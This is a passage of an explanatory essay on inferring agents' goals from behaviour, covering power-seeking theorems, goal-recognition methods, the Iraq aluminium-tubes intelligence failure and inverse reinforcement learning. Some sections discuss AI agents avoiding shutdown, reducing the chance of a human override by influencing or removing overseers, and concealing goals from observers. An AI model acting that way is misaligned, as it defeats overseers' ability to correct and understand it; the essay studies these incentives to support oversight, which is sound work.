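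Suppose each reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking any goal and rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. They prove that, under certain conditions on the environment, an action leading to more options is optimal for at least as many of these rearrangements as an action leading to fewer. In a small environment with a shutdown state, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements if the agent maximises its long-run average reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and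 Prasad Tadepalli, raises this to at least three-quarters. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These shares also measure how much an observer could learn from the agent's choice. If all the rearrangements are equally likely, an observer who sees the agent avoid shutdown can rule out at most a quarter of them, while one who sees it enter shutdown can rule out at least three-quarters, ignoring ties. If Pac-Man deliberately died at once, the observer could rule out all but about one goal in a million.

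*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources more directly. It divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility for the final state of each. Resources from one region can make actions possible in another. A "free lunch" is a plan that needs no resources to start, uses none up and produces new ones. If a region offers a free lunch and the agent doesn't care what happens there, at least one of the agent's best strategies takes resources from the region, whatever else it wants. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach, all of its best strategies take some. This holds even for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than anything it could lose in the region.

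An agent that leaves such resources alone therefore reveals more about its goals than one that takes them. Either it has no good use for them, or it values the region at least as much as what it could have gained.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants bits set to 1, and wants this more in some regions than in others. It can burn a bit, destroying it, to gain one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip a bit. If there are enough zeros elsewhere to flip, an agent that doesn't care about a region burns all or all but one of its bits. An agent that does care about the region may also burn bits there for energy, but it sets some to 1 and keeps them.

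Their example also shows how an observer can misread an agent's goals. Suppose an agent cares most about region B, less about C and least about A. There is a 1 in A and a 0 in each of B and C, and the agent needs energy to fix the bit in B. It burns the bit in C, because the 0 there is currently worth nothing to it, while the 1 in A is worth something. An observer who assumed that agents burn whatever matters least to them would wrongly conclude that the agent cares more about A than about C.

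### Random desires

Gallow finds much less convergence when we know nothing about an agent's desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and makes three assumptions. We expect every possible world to satisfy her equally well, we think she is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount, and we can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes others. He proves that for any two one-off acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing resources and the other is dancing.

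Each choice between two such acts lets an observer rule out half of the desires Sia might have had, which is the most that a choice between two options can rule out on average.

The result is compatible with Tarsney's. A one-off act leads to a single lottery, and one lottery can't include another. But money gives an agent power because the agent can choose later what to do with it.

When Sia has more than two options, or further choices to make later, Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, but the effect can be small. In his illustration with three acts, her probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. She is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later and, at least in many simple cases, towards keeping her current desires. He doesn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources.

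The bias towards later choices can be large. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and she values them independently, she takes the first only if it is her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits. An observer who sees her wait learns only that the first prize isn't her favourite, while one who sees her take it learns which prize is. Gallow warns that this isn't a bias towards survival. If Sia could play Russian roulette repeatedly, with a new choice each time she survived, the bias would favour playing, since the safe option ends the game.

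Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even the bias towards keeping desires. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent that resists changes to its goals may reveal something particular about itself.

Gallow's assumption of independence is probably too strong for most agents we are likely to meet. He lets Sia care about means as well as ends, so a clinic that wins with bought tickets and a clinic that wins by luck are different worlds, and we can't infer how much she likes one from how much she likes the other. But an agent that wants the clinic will usually want it about as much either way. The more this holds, the closer we come to Tarsney's model, in which every agent prefers to have the money. In an online reply to critics of a draft, Gallow said that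 the place to object was his way of spreading probabilities over desires, but he wanted to know which probabilities to use instead.

### Which goals an agent is likely to have

Thorstad makes a related objection to Turner and colleagues. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there. Thorstad sees two possible responses. We could accept that most agents would choose to count sheep, which would give us an easy way to make them harmless. Or we could say that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them alike, in which case counting rearrangements is a poor guide to what agents will do.

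Thorstad's deeper objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him much more likely to commit any of these crimes. Most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but his upbringing could hardly have given him those values. Training may likewise make an AI agent far more likely to have some goals than others.

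This objection also applies to observers. The claim that avoiding shutdown rules out at most a quarter of goals relies on treating all the rearrangements as equally likely, which is a poor assumption about a trained system. An observer comparing two particular goals doesn't need that assumption, because the likelihood ratio between them doesn't depend on how many other goals would favour the same choice. The observer still needs prior odds, but can base them on what is known about the agent's training and instructions.

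Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow without using probabilities over goals. If an agent regards its goal as settled, the possibility of a human override lowers how much of that goal it can expect to achieve. Other things being equal, the agent therefore benefits from making an override less likely, whatever the goal is. Clark excludes goals that depend on the welfare of the people who hold the override, and agents that think the override might correct their mistakes. He also concedes that he has shown only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so his argument doesn't predict what an agent will do.

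The agent might respond to the override by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing its overseers or removing them, depending on how much it would have to give up in each case. Clark points out that an agent whose goal is human welfare can't destroy humanity without defeating that goal, but it could still try to make sure that nobody ever uses the override. An agent with a quite different goal might choose the same gentle methods because it would give up less by using them, so their use is only weak evidence that an agent's goal is benign.

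## Resources that few goals require, and the point where plans separate

An observer usually learns more about an agent's goal from seeing it buy a rare laboratory reagent than from seeing it rent computing power. Goal recognition, a research field closely tied to automated planning, provides ways to calculate how much more the observer learns and to measure how long an agent can work towards its goal before its actions reveal it.

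A goal recognition problem has three parts: a list of candidate goals, a planning model, and the agent's observed steps. The planning model describes the starting situation and every available action, including what must be true before the agent can take it and what it changes. The observer has to work out which candidate goal the agent is pursuing, often without having seen every step.

### Landmarks and how many goals share them

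A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches a given goal. If only one reagent can start a certain reaction, having that reagent is a landmark for any goal that requires the reaction, whether the agent buys, makes or steals it. Having a faster computer isn't a landmark if it would only speed up the work.

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, used landmarks to recognise goals. To check whether a fact is a landmark, their program removes every action that could make the fact true. If the agent can then no longer reach the goal, the fact is a landmark. Finding all the landmarks can be as hard as planning itself, so the program runs this test on a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything, and may miss some landmarks as a result.

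Pereira and colleagues give each landmark a weight, which they call its uniqueness and which is lower the more candidate goals share the landmark. They then use the weights to score the goals:

weight of a landmark = 1 / number of candidate goals that need it

score of a goal = weight of its landmarks achieved so far / weight of all its landmarks

Suppose there are ten candidate goals and all of them need cash and computing power, which therefore weigh 0.1 each. One goal also needs a particular reagent that no other goal needs, so the reagent weighs 1 and that goal's landmarks weigh 1.2 in total. Cash and computing power together bring its score to only 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17. The reagent alone would bring it to 1 / 1.2, or about 0.83. If each of the other nine goals also needs one thing that no other goal does, the scores are:

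| What the agent has acquired | Score of the reagent goal | Score of each other goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash and computing power | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The reagent only | 0.83 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0.17 |

The scores can mislead if the other nine goals need only cash and computing power. Each then scores 1 as soon as the agent has both, even if the agent is on its way to buy the reagent. Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always gets the highest score, possibly tied with others, when the observer sees the whole plan without errors. But their proof leaves out cases where one candidate goal is part of another.

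These scores aren't probabilities, and they don't account for how common each goal was to begin with. But if the ten goals are equally likely and every agent acquires exactly what its goal needs, a landmark's weight equals the probability of each goal that needs it, given that the agent has acquired it. An observer who sees an agent acquire something that two of the goals need can rule out the other eight and give each of those two a probability of 1/2. For the reagent, the probability is 1.

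Real agents also acquire things they don't need. If agents with each of the other nine goals would buy the reagent 5% of the time, the probability that a buyer has the reagent goal is 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.05), or about 69%. So the weight is a good guide to which purchases to watch, but an observer still has to estimate how often agents with other goals would make the same purchase.

### A worked example, and how accurate the scores are

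Pereira and colleagues illustrate their method with Blocks-World, a standard test problem in which an agent stacks lettered blocks. The candidate goals are stacks that spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. Block D starts on top of B, and E on top of A. The observer sees only two of the agent's actions, lifting E off A and putting it on D. The method then scores RED at 0.58, BED at 0.42 and SAD at 0.44, so it correctly picks RED.

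The agent's actions don't justify that choice, however. Both RED and BED need E on top of D, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. RED scores higher than BED because block R was already on the table with nothing on it before the agent did anything. The score measures how close a goal is to completion, which isn't quite the same as how much the agent's behaviour supports it.

The method still did fairly well in tests. Pereira and colleagues ran it on 1,076 Blocks-World problems with about 20 candidate goals each, so guessing would be right about 5% of the time. With 10% of the plan visible, or about two actions, the true goal got the highest score in 31.6% of problems. This rose to 51.4% with 30% visible, 60.1% with half, 79.1% with 70%, and 100% with the whole plan. The method did better in a domain where a hacker breaks into servers, vandalises them or steals information. There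 it picked the right goal out of 15 in 64.7% of problems after about two actions, and in 94.2% with half the plan visible.

An observer who considers several goals can do better early on. When Pereira and colleagues also accepted goals that scored within 20 percentage points of the top goal, the Blocks-World figure for 10% of the plan rose from 31.6% to 67.1%. But the method then returned about six goals on average instead of one.

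It's less clear that the weights themselves help. Pereira and colleagues also tested a simpler score that measures how much of each part of a goal the agent has completed and ignores how many goals share a landmark. In Blocks-World it was right 39.9% of the time with 10% of the plan visible and 84.7% with 70% visible, more often than the weighted score at both levels. Across all 15 domains, the simpler score was often more accurate, while the weighted score usually left fewer candidate goals. Rare requirements are more informative, but dividing by the number of goals that share them is only a rough way to account for this.

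### How long an agent can go without showing its goal

Before an agent reaches a landmark that distinguishes its goal, it may take many steps that would suit other goals too. The *worst-case distinctiveness* of an environment is the greatest number of steps an agent can take there before revealing its goal. The usual version assumes that the agent always follows one of the best plans for its goal, so the goal stays hidden as long as the steps taken so far could also begin a best plan for another goal.

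With the three words, an agent can take at most four actions before revealing which one it is building. An agent building RED or BED takes D off B, puts D on the table, takes E off A and puts E on D. Only its fifth action, picking up either R or B, shows which word it wants. An agent building SAD would take the same first three actions but then put E somewhere else.

*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid five squares wide. The robot starts in the middle of the bottom row, and its goal is one of the two top corners. Each corner is six moves away, four up and two to the left or right. The robot can make all four upward moves first without revealing which corner is its goal.

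This is the worst case, and an ordinary robot would usually reveal its goal sooner. There are 15 shortest routes to each corner. If the robot picks one at random, its first move has a one-in-three chance of being sideways, and it makes only about 1.3 upward moves on average before it turns. An agent that wanted to conceal its goal would choose the one route that makes four upward moves before turning.

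A branch of the field called goal recognition design studies how to change the environment to shorten this stretch. In the grid, blocking the upward move from the starting square forces the robot to go left or right at once, which reduces the worst-case distinctiveness from four to zero. The robot can still reach either corner in six moves.

Someone who runs AI agents could probably do the same with resources. If each agent starts with a standard allowance of computing power and general reference works, its first request is more likely to be for something specific to its goal, because it already has what every agent wants. Bundling has the opposite effect. If gene sequences and share prices are available only as a package, buying the package doesn't reveal which of them the agent wanted.

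Goals are harder to infer when agents make mistakes. If the robot sometimes wanders, a move to the left no longer proves that it is heading for the left corner. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) addressed this with a model of how agents actually behave. They trained a neural network to predict a grid's worst-case distinctiveness for a given kind of agent, and used its predictions to decide which squares to block or unblock. In simulations with agents that put too much weight on immediate rewards, their method reduced worst-case distinctiveness more than simpler search methods did.

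Kasumba and colleagues also tested the approach on people. In one experiment, 200 online workers found their way to marked goals on six-by-six grids. A model based on the assumption that people always take a shortest route predicted 71% of the workers' moves, while a model trained on other workers' moves predicted 84%. In another experiment, 200 workers each tried to reach goals on 30 grids, either in their original form or as redesigned by one of three methods. People heading for different goals had the fewest moves in common on the grids that the researchers had redesigned with the trained model. On those grids, a standard Bayesian method also identified the workers' goals more accurately from only the first part of each route.

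The redesigns could make up to 20 changes to a 36-square grid, far more than most real environments allow. The method also assumes that the observer sees everything and that people don't change how they behave. Still, the experiments show that a better environment can help an observer even when agents aren't perfectly rational, as long as the model of their behaviour is realistic.

### Language models as observers

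The landmark method needs someone to describe every action in a formal language, which is impractical for most things an AI agent might do. A language model could be a more flexible observer. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested how well four language models recognise goals without examples or special training. They used Blocks-World and three other domains, which involved campus activities, delivery drivers and robots that move containers. Each language model received the planning model, the candidate goals and the observed actions. It had to score every goal, name the most likely goal or goals, and then explain its answer. An answer counted as accurate if it named the true goal, even alongside others.

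| Share of the plan visible | Landmark method | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, did best among the language models. It led the landmark method early on partly because it guessed more goals. With 10% of the plan visible, it named 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method, and a smaller share of its guesses were right. With the whole plan visible, it named only 1.3 and was nearly as accurate as the landmark method.

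The other models had more trouble as observations accumulated. GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. GPT-5.4 became less accurate as the visible share of the plan rose from 10% to 30%. Over that range, it also cut the number of goals it named from 4.6 to 2.0, so it seems to have narrowed its list faster than the evidence justified. In the container domain, where full plans averaged 52 actions, it found the true goal in only 54% of problems even when it could see every action.

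The explanations suggest several causes. GPT-4o gave reasons that contradicted its own scores, and in one case claimed that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. GPT-5.4 was given all the actions in one problem but worked out the final stack of ten blocks incorrectly. GPT-OSS sometimes mistook a halfway stage for the finished result. Qwen 3.5 often returned nothing, and at least once it called the observed actions impossible because intermediate actions were missing. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is combining a growing series of observations, rather than knowing the domain.

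The test may understate what the models can do. The prompt didn't tell them that actions could be missing from the middle of a plan, and it made them give their scores before their explanations. GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while GPT-OSS produced between about 6,800 and 11,200, which suggests that GPT-5.4 did much less reasoning. Stronger models have come out since. The results still show that a model's accuracy with a little evidence is a poor predictor of its accuracy with a lot.

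Recognising a goal is harder without a list to choose from. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave language models problems in which a simulated person had told a robot only some of their goals. The models saw the plan the person expected the robot to follow, which was based partly on false beliefs about the starting situation. They had to name all the person's goals, and an answer was correct only if it included every goal and nothing else.

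Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models tested, was fully correct on 52% of problems about planetary rovers but only 12% of those about satellites. Gemma-4-26B was fully correct on 4% to 31% of problems, depending on which of five domains they came from. Some answers left goals out, and many added goals the person didn't have. In Blocks-World, 25% of Qwen's answers included added goals, as did 82% of those from another model, Mistral. This is an easy mistake because a plan brings about many things that nobody wanted for their own sake.

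None of the models asked the person anything until Sikes and Sreedharan told them to. Another language model, which knew the goals, answered their questions. Asking questions raised Gemma's share of fully correct answers in Blocks-World from 13% to 42%, but lowered Qwen's in the rover problems from 52% to 37%. The replies sometimes contained errors, and both models added unwanted goals more often after reading them.

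### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Most goal recognition tests give the observer an accurate planning model and a list of possible goals that includes the true one. An observer of real events has to produce both, and can get both wrong. Most American intelligence agencies made both mistakes in 2002, when they concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for a nuclear weapons programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of an official US inquiry's 2005 report, explains how this happened.

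In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and they later obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA thought the tubes were most likely for gas centrifuges, which spin at very high speed to enrich uranium. In October 2002 a joint assessment by the agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were more likely for ordinary artillery rockets.

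The tubes had the same alloy and dimensions, down to the thickness of the walls, as those Iraq already used to make an 81-millimetre rocket, a use it had declared to international inspectors in 1996. But the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed that the tubes' material, dimensions, cost and precision far exceeded what anything non-nuclear would need. If that had been true, the tubes would have had a uniqueness weight close to 1 for the nuclear goal. Adding the rocket to the list of candidate goals lowers the weight to 1/2.

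The tubes weren't strictly a landmark for either goal. Iraq had built centrifuges with carbon-fibre rotors before 1991, although the CIA argued that aluminium designs were the only ones it had managed without much foreign help. Iraq could also make rockets from lower-quality tubes, and later did. An observer therefore had to ask which programme was more likely to order these particular tubes. According to the WMD Commission, the analysts instead concentrated on whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, and every agency agreed that they could.

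Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst initially thinks a nuclear purpose is four times as likely as rockets. A rocket programme has a 50% chance of ordering tubes that exactly match its existing rocket, and a centrifuge programme has a 2% chance of ordering the same tubes by coincidence. If those tubes are ordered, the likelihood ratio is 25 to 1 in favour of rockets. The posterior odds are then 25 to 4, which raises the probability of rockets from 20% to about 86%.

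The other particulars of the purchase didn't favour centrifuges much either:

| What Iraq wanted | How supporters of the centrifuge theory read it | What they missed or discounted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A high-strength alloy | Suggested a nuclear use | At least 14 other countries used it in rockets |
| A price of up to $17.50 per tube | High enough to show a priority | An American maker quoted $19.27 for less precise tubes |
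| Very precise dimensions | Excessive for rockets | Less precise than Iraq's earlier centrifuge parts |
| Enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges | Consistent with a large programme | No country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many |

Some of the missing information was easy to get. The army's rocket specialists, whose opinion strengthened the CIA's confidence, later said they hadn't known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them within the government in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

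The analysts also explained the evidence for rockets as an Iraqi cover story. If a centrifuge programme had deliberately copied the rocket's dimensions, the match would be equally probable under both theories and wouldn't help an observer choose between them. But some analysts treated Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as support for the centrifuge theory. This reasoning is sound only if they would have counted a different statement, or silence, as evidence against that theory. The former head of Iraq's enrichment programme later told investigators that rockets would have made a poor cover, since Iraq had trouble importing anything at all.

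After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges and concluded that rockets were the best explanation. It still found it odd that Iraq kept trying to buy such precise tubes abroad, because Iraq had used less precise ones in its rockets before and had accepted lower-quality local ones just before the war. The group concluded that the reasons were mostly bureaucratic, as engineers under pressure from a demanding boss had tightened the specifications to look effective or in the hope of making the rockets more accurate. An observer who assumed that every detail of the order served the programme's goal would have read too much into its precision.

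The WMD Commission acknowledges that the evidence is easier to judge in hindsight, but the Department of Energy, the State Department's bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency had all favoured the rocket explanation before the war. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a Senate committee also concluded the information available to the agencies had pointed to rockets.

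The Department of Energy interpreted the tubes correctly but still believed, wrongly, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of reports that Iraq was seeking magnets, balancing machines and uranium and bringing its nuclear scientists back together.

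## What effort, order and stopping show about wants and beliefs

The analysts who misread Iraq's tube orders took the price as a sign of how much Iraq wanted the tubes. They misjudged the price, but the principle is sound. An agent that always takes its best option will give up c for something only if it expects the thing to be worth at least c, and will refuse only if it expects the thing to be worth no more than c. An observer who sees which exchanges the agent accepts and refuses can therefore narrow down what it thinks the thing is worth. In the umbrella example, anyone who gives up 0.5 units for the forecast must mind getting wet more than the traveller's companion does, because the companion would give up nothing for it.

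How much a choice reveals depends on how hard the action is for that particular agent. *In Pursuit of Knowledge*, by Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger, tested whether four- and five-year-olds understand this, using a strong puppet that lifted boxes easily and a weak one that struggled. In one experiment, both puppets declined to lift a box to see what was under it, and 75% of the 48 children judged that the strong puppet already knew what was there. In another experiment with 48 children, both puppets lifted the box, and 67% judged that the weak puppet was the one that really wanted to know. Chance was 50% in both experiments. Two control studies suggest that the children weren't simply assuming that strong puppets know more.

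Even preschoolers seem to infer that someone who turns down easily available information already knows it, and that someone who works to get something wants it. But the effort an agent makes shows only what it *expected* to gain. For example, the German handlers clearly wanted to know about the "crusher" tank, even though it didn't exist.

### Order and stopping

The order of a search can reveal what an agent believes as well as what it wants. Suppose a historian needs a letter that is in one of two archives. The near archive takes a day to search and the far one takes three. She can expect to find the letter sooner by starting with the near archive, unless she thinks the far one is more than three times as likely to have it. So an observer who sees her start with the far archive learns something about her beliefs. If the archives hold different letters, though, she may want the one in the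 far archive.

The point where a search stops shows how sure the agent wanted to be before acting, which depends on what it could lose by being wrong. Recall the cautious doctor, who counts a missed case as a loss of 4 and a needless treatment as a loss of 1, and the sparing doctor, who reverses these losses. Half of their patients are sick. Suppose they now have a test that is right 75% of the time, costs 0.05, and can be done at most twice per patient. If they never make mistakes, this is what they do:

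| First result | Cautious doctor | Sparing doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Treats the patient | Tests again |
| Negative | Tests again | Sends the patient home |

The cautious doctor treats anyone with more than a 20% chance of being sick. After a positive result the chance is 75%, and a negative second result would only lower it to 50%, so she stops testing. After a negative result the chance is 25%, still too high to send the patient home, but a second negative would lower it to 10%, so she tests again. The sparing doctor reasons the same way about needless treatment.

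Both doctors order the first test, so an observer can only tell them apart by what they do next. If they follow the noisy-choice rule with β = 4 when deciding whether to test again, then after a negative result, a second test favours the cautious doctor by about 1.6 to 1, and stopping favours the sparing doctor by about 2.1 to 1. The observer has to know the first result, because a second test after a *positive* result would point to the sparing doctor instead.

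### Inverse active sensing

Real doctors choose among many tests and can run out of time. In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) developed a method for inferring such a decision-maker's priorities from their "active sensing", which means their choices of what information to gather, when to stop and what to conclude.

They describe a doctor's priorities by how much she loses in each case:

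loss = a(d) · [wrong diagnosis] + b(d) · [missed deadline] + Σ c(t) · price(t)

Here d is the patient's actual disease. Each square bracket equals 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every test t that the doctor orders. The observer wants to find the weights a, b and c, which can differ between diseases and between tests. For example, a doctor may care more about missing a cancer than about missing a cold, or may dislike one test more than its price would explain.

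The deadline is an event, such as a complication, that ends the chance to make a diagnosis. Nobody knows when it will come, but its probability at each step depends on the disease and on the test, since an invasive test may be riskier. When no complication occurs, the doctor can therefore infer that diseases that tend to cause one early are less likely.

The method first uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability the doctor should assign to each disease after each test result. Then, for any given set of weights, it calculates the future loss she should expect from ordering each test or announcing each diagnosis. An ideal doctor stops testing as soon as some diagnosis has an expected loss no higher than that of any further test. She therefore needs less certainty to diagnose a disease when missing it would carry a large loss.

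Third, the method applies the noisy-choice rule to these moves, which gives a probability for everything the doctor did under any set of weights w:

P(w | record) ∝ P(w) × Π P(move | beliefs at the time, w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Π means multiplying together the probabilities of all her moves with all her patients. P(w) is how plausible the weights seemed before her moves were observed. In practice, a program moves randomly among possible sets of weights, visiting each in proportion to its probability. This produces a distribution over weights instead of a single best guess, which is useful because several sets of weights usually fit the same behaviour.

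Jarrett and van der Schaar tested the method on simulated decision-makers. In one simulation, a doctor checked patients for conditions that could complicate surgery, and weighted the two possible errors at 0.25 and 0.75. From 300 cases, the method correctly identified which error mattered more to the doctor and gave the true weights the highest probability. In another simulation, one hospital secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease. The method detected this from 300 of the hospital's cases and found no such bias in 1,000 cases from other hospitals.

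The third test was harder because the simulated agent looked only one step ahead, while the method assumed that it planned optimally. The method still put the agent's priorities in the right order. Jarrett and van der Schaar argue that the weights show what a doctor *in effect* prioritises, whether or not they describe what goes on in the doctor's head. The results would be meaningless, though, if the behaviour were completely unlike the model, as with someone who ordered tests at random.

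These tests show that the method works when its assumptions are roughly true, but not how often those assumptions are true of real doctors. The observer must know how accurate and risky each medical test is, what the doctor believed at the start, and what every result was. Even then, the observer can learn only the relative sizes of the weights. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the observer can't distinguish a doctor who cares twice as much about everything from one who chooses more reliably.

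Often an observer can't see what evidence the agent found. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with this case, assuming that the observer knows the truth the agent was trying to discover and sees what it did in several environments. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's rewards or penalties from its behaviour.) The paper considers how the observer could check whether the agent stopped at the best time and, if so, estimate how bad its errors were for it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that a problem about when to stop can be converted into a single choice by an agent for whom attention takes effort, so an observer can use the same procedure for both kinds of problem.

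### Why an agent might ignore a source

All these methods need some account of what the agent believes, because an agent has no reason to look up what it already knows. If it ignores a source, there are at least four possible reasons:

| Why the agent ignores the source | What would support this explanation |
| --- | --- |
| It has no use for the information | It is ignorant of the answer but ignores even free, reliable sources |
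| It already knows the answer | It goes on to act correctly without looking |
| The price is too high | It uses the source when the price falls |
| It thinks the source is unreliable | It pays for another source on the same question |

Only the first reason is directly about the agent's goal, and an observer who overlooks the others can badly overestimate the evidence. In the earlier example, goal 1 depends on statement A and goal 2 on statement B. With β = 4, an agent looking up B is normally 7.4-to-1 evidence for goal 2. But if an agent with goal 1 would already know whether A is true, neither lookup would help it, so it would look up B half the time. The lookup is then only 1.8-to-1 evidence for goal 2.

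An agent's knowledge can also make its search more revealing. If an agent uses a lot of resources to get an answer it already has and is sure of, it must want something else from the source.

Mistaken beliefs also make it harder to infer what an agent wants from when it stops gathering information. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, simulated two doctors who both stopped testing too early. Each doctor gained 10 points for a correct diagnosis, lost 36 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for each test, which was right 70% of the time. An unbiased doctor would diagnose the disease after three positive results in a row, but these doctors did so after two. One overestimated how informative the tests were, while the other judged the evidence correctly but was satisfied with less of it.

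Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that neither doctor has such a bias, so it attributed the early stopping to their preferences. For both doctors, a wrong diagnosis was actually 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good. The method estimated this ratio at 2.7 for the doctor who overrated the tests and 2.6 for the other. An observer using it would have concluded that both doctors cared too little about mistakes, and couldn't have told them apart.

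Jarrett and colleagues could tell them apart with a method that takes the rewards as given and infers the biases. That is reasonable for a health service that has already decided how bad each error is. It doesn't help someone trying to find out what an agent wants, because the method takes that as an input.

They also applied it to records of 1,737 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where clinicians decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. The clinicians appeared less optimistic, meaning less prone to overrate evidence, with women, patients over 75 and patients with a genetic risk factor. This fits medical knowledge about who is at risk, but there was no independent measure of the clinicians' biases to check it against.

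### The student and the food trucks

People routinely infer wants and beliefs together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known model of how they do it. In one of its examples, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks sometimes come to campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean truck.

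When a man walks past a Korean food truck, finds a Lebanese one and then goes back to the Korean truck, most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. He would have stopped at the Korean truck if he liked Korean food best, or stayed at the Lebanese truck if he liked that best. So he must have hoped for the Mexican truck, and his return shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. People also infer that he had thought the Mexican truck was probably there.

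This inference depends on what he found. If the far space is empty and he comes back, observers can tell that he hoped for something better than Korean food, but not whether it was Lebanese or Mexican.

Baker and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model. For a single step it is:

P(beliefs, desires, view, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | view, old beliefs) × P(view | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

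The "situation" is where the student and the trucks are, and the "view" is what he can see from there. The last term on the right-hand side is the starting point, where many combinations of beliefs and desires are about equally plausible. Working back from there, the model calculates what the student would see, how this would change his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to take the step he took. Each step takes him a little effort, and he chooses by the noisy-choice rule. The combinations that make his actual route most probable gain the most support.

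In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 short animations of such routes. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the far space. In the second experiment, 176 participants were instead told that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and had to work out from the agent's route where the three carts were. The Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed.

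In one route, the agent looks at the north spot, then the west spot, and returns to the north to eat. Nearly everyone inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. That inference makes sense only if the agent hoped to find the Afghan cart and then found it closed.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the agent always knows where everything is, and another that walking costs nothing. The third ignored minds altogether and predicted people's answers from the agent's movements towards or away from each place. The table shows how closely each model's predictions followed people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none:

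| Model | What the student likes | What he believed | Where the carts are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving beliefs out of the model also made its predictions about desires worse. If the student already knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building, his detour would make no sense. Leaving out the effort of walking had a similar effect, because a student who loves Korean food might then walk around the building for no reason. The movement model did nearly as well as the full model on beliefs, but its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and didn't capture the finer differences. Its weights also had to be fitted separately for each experiment.

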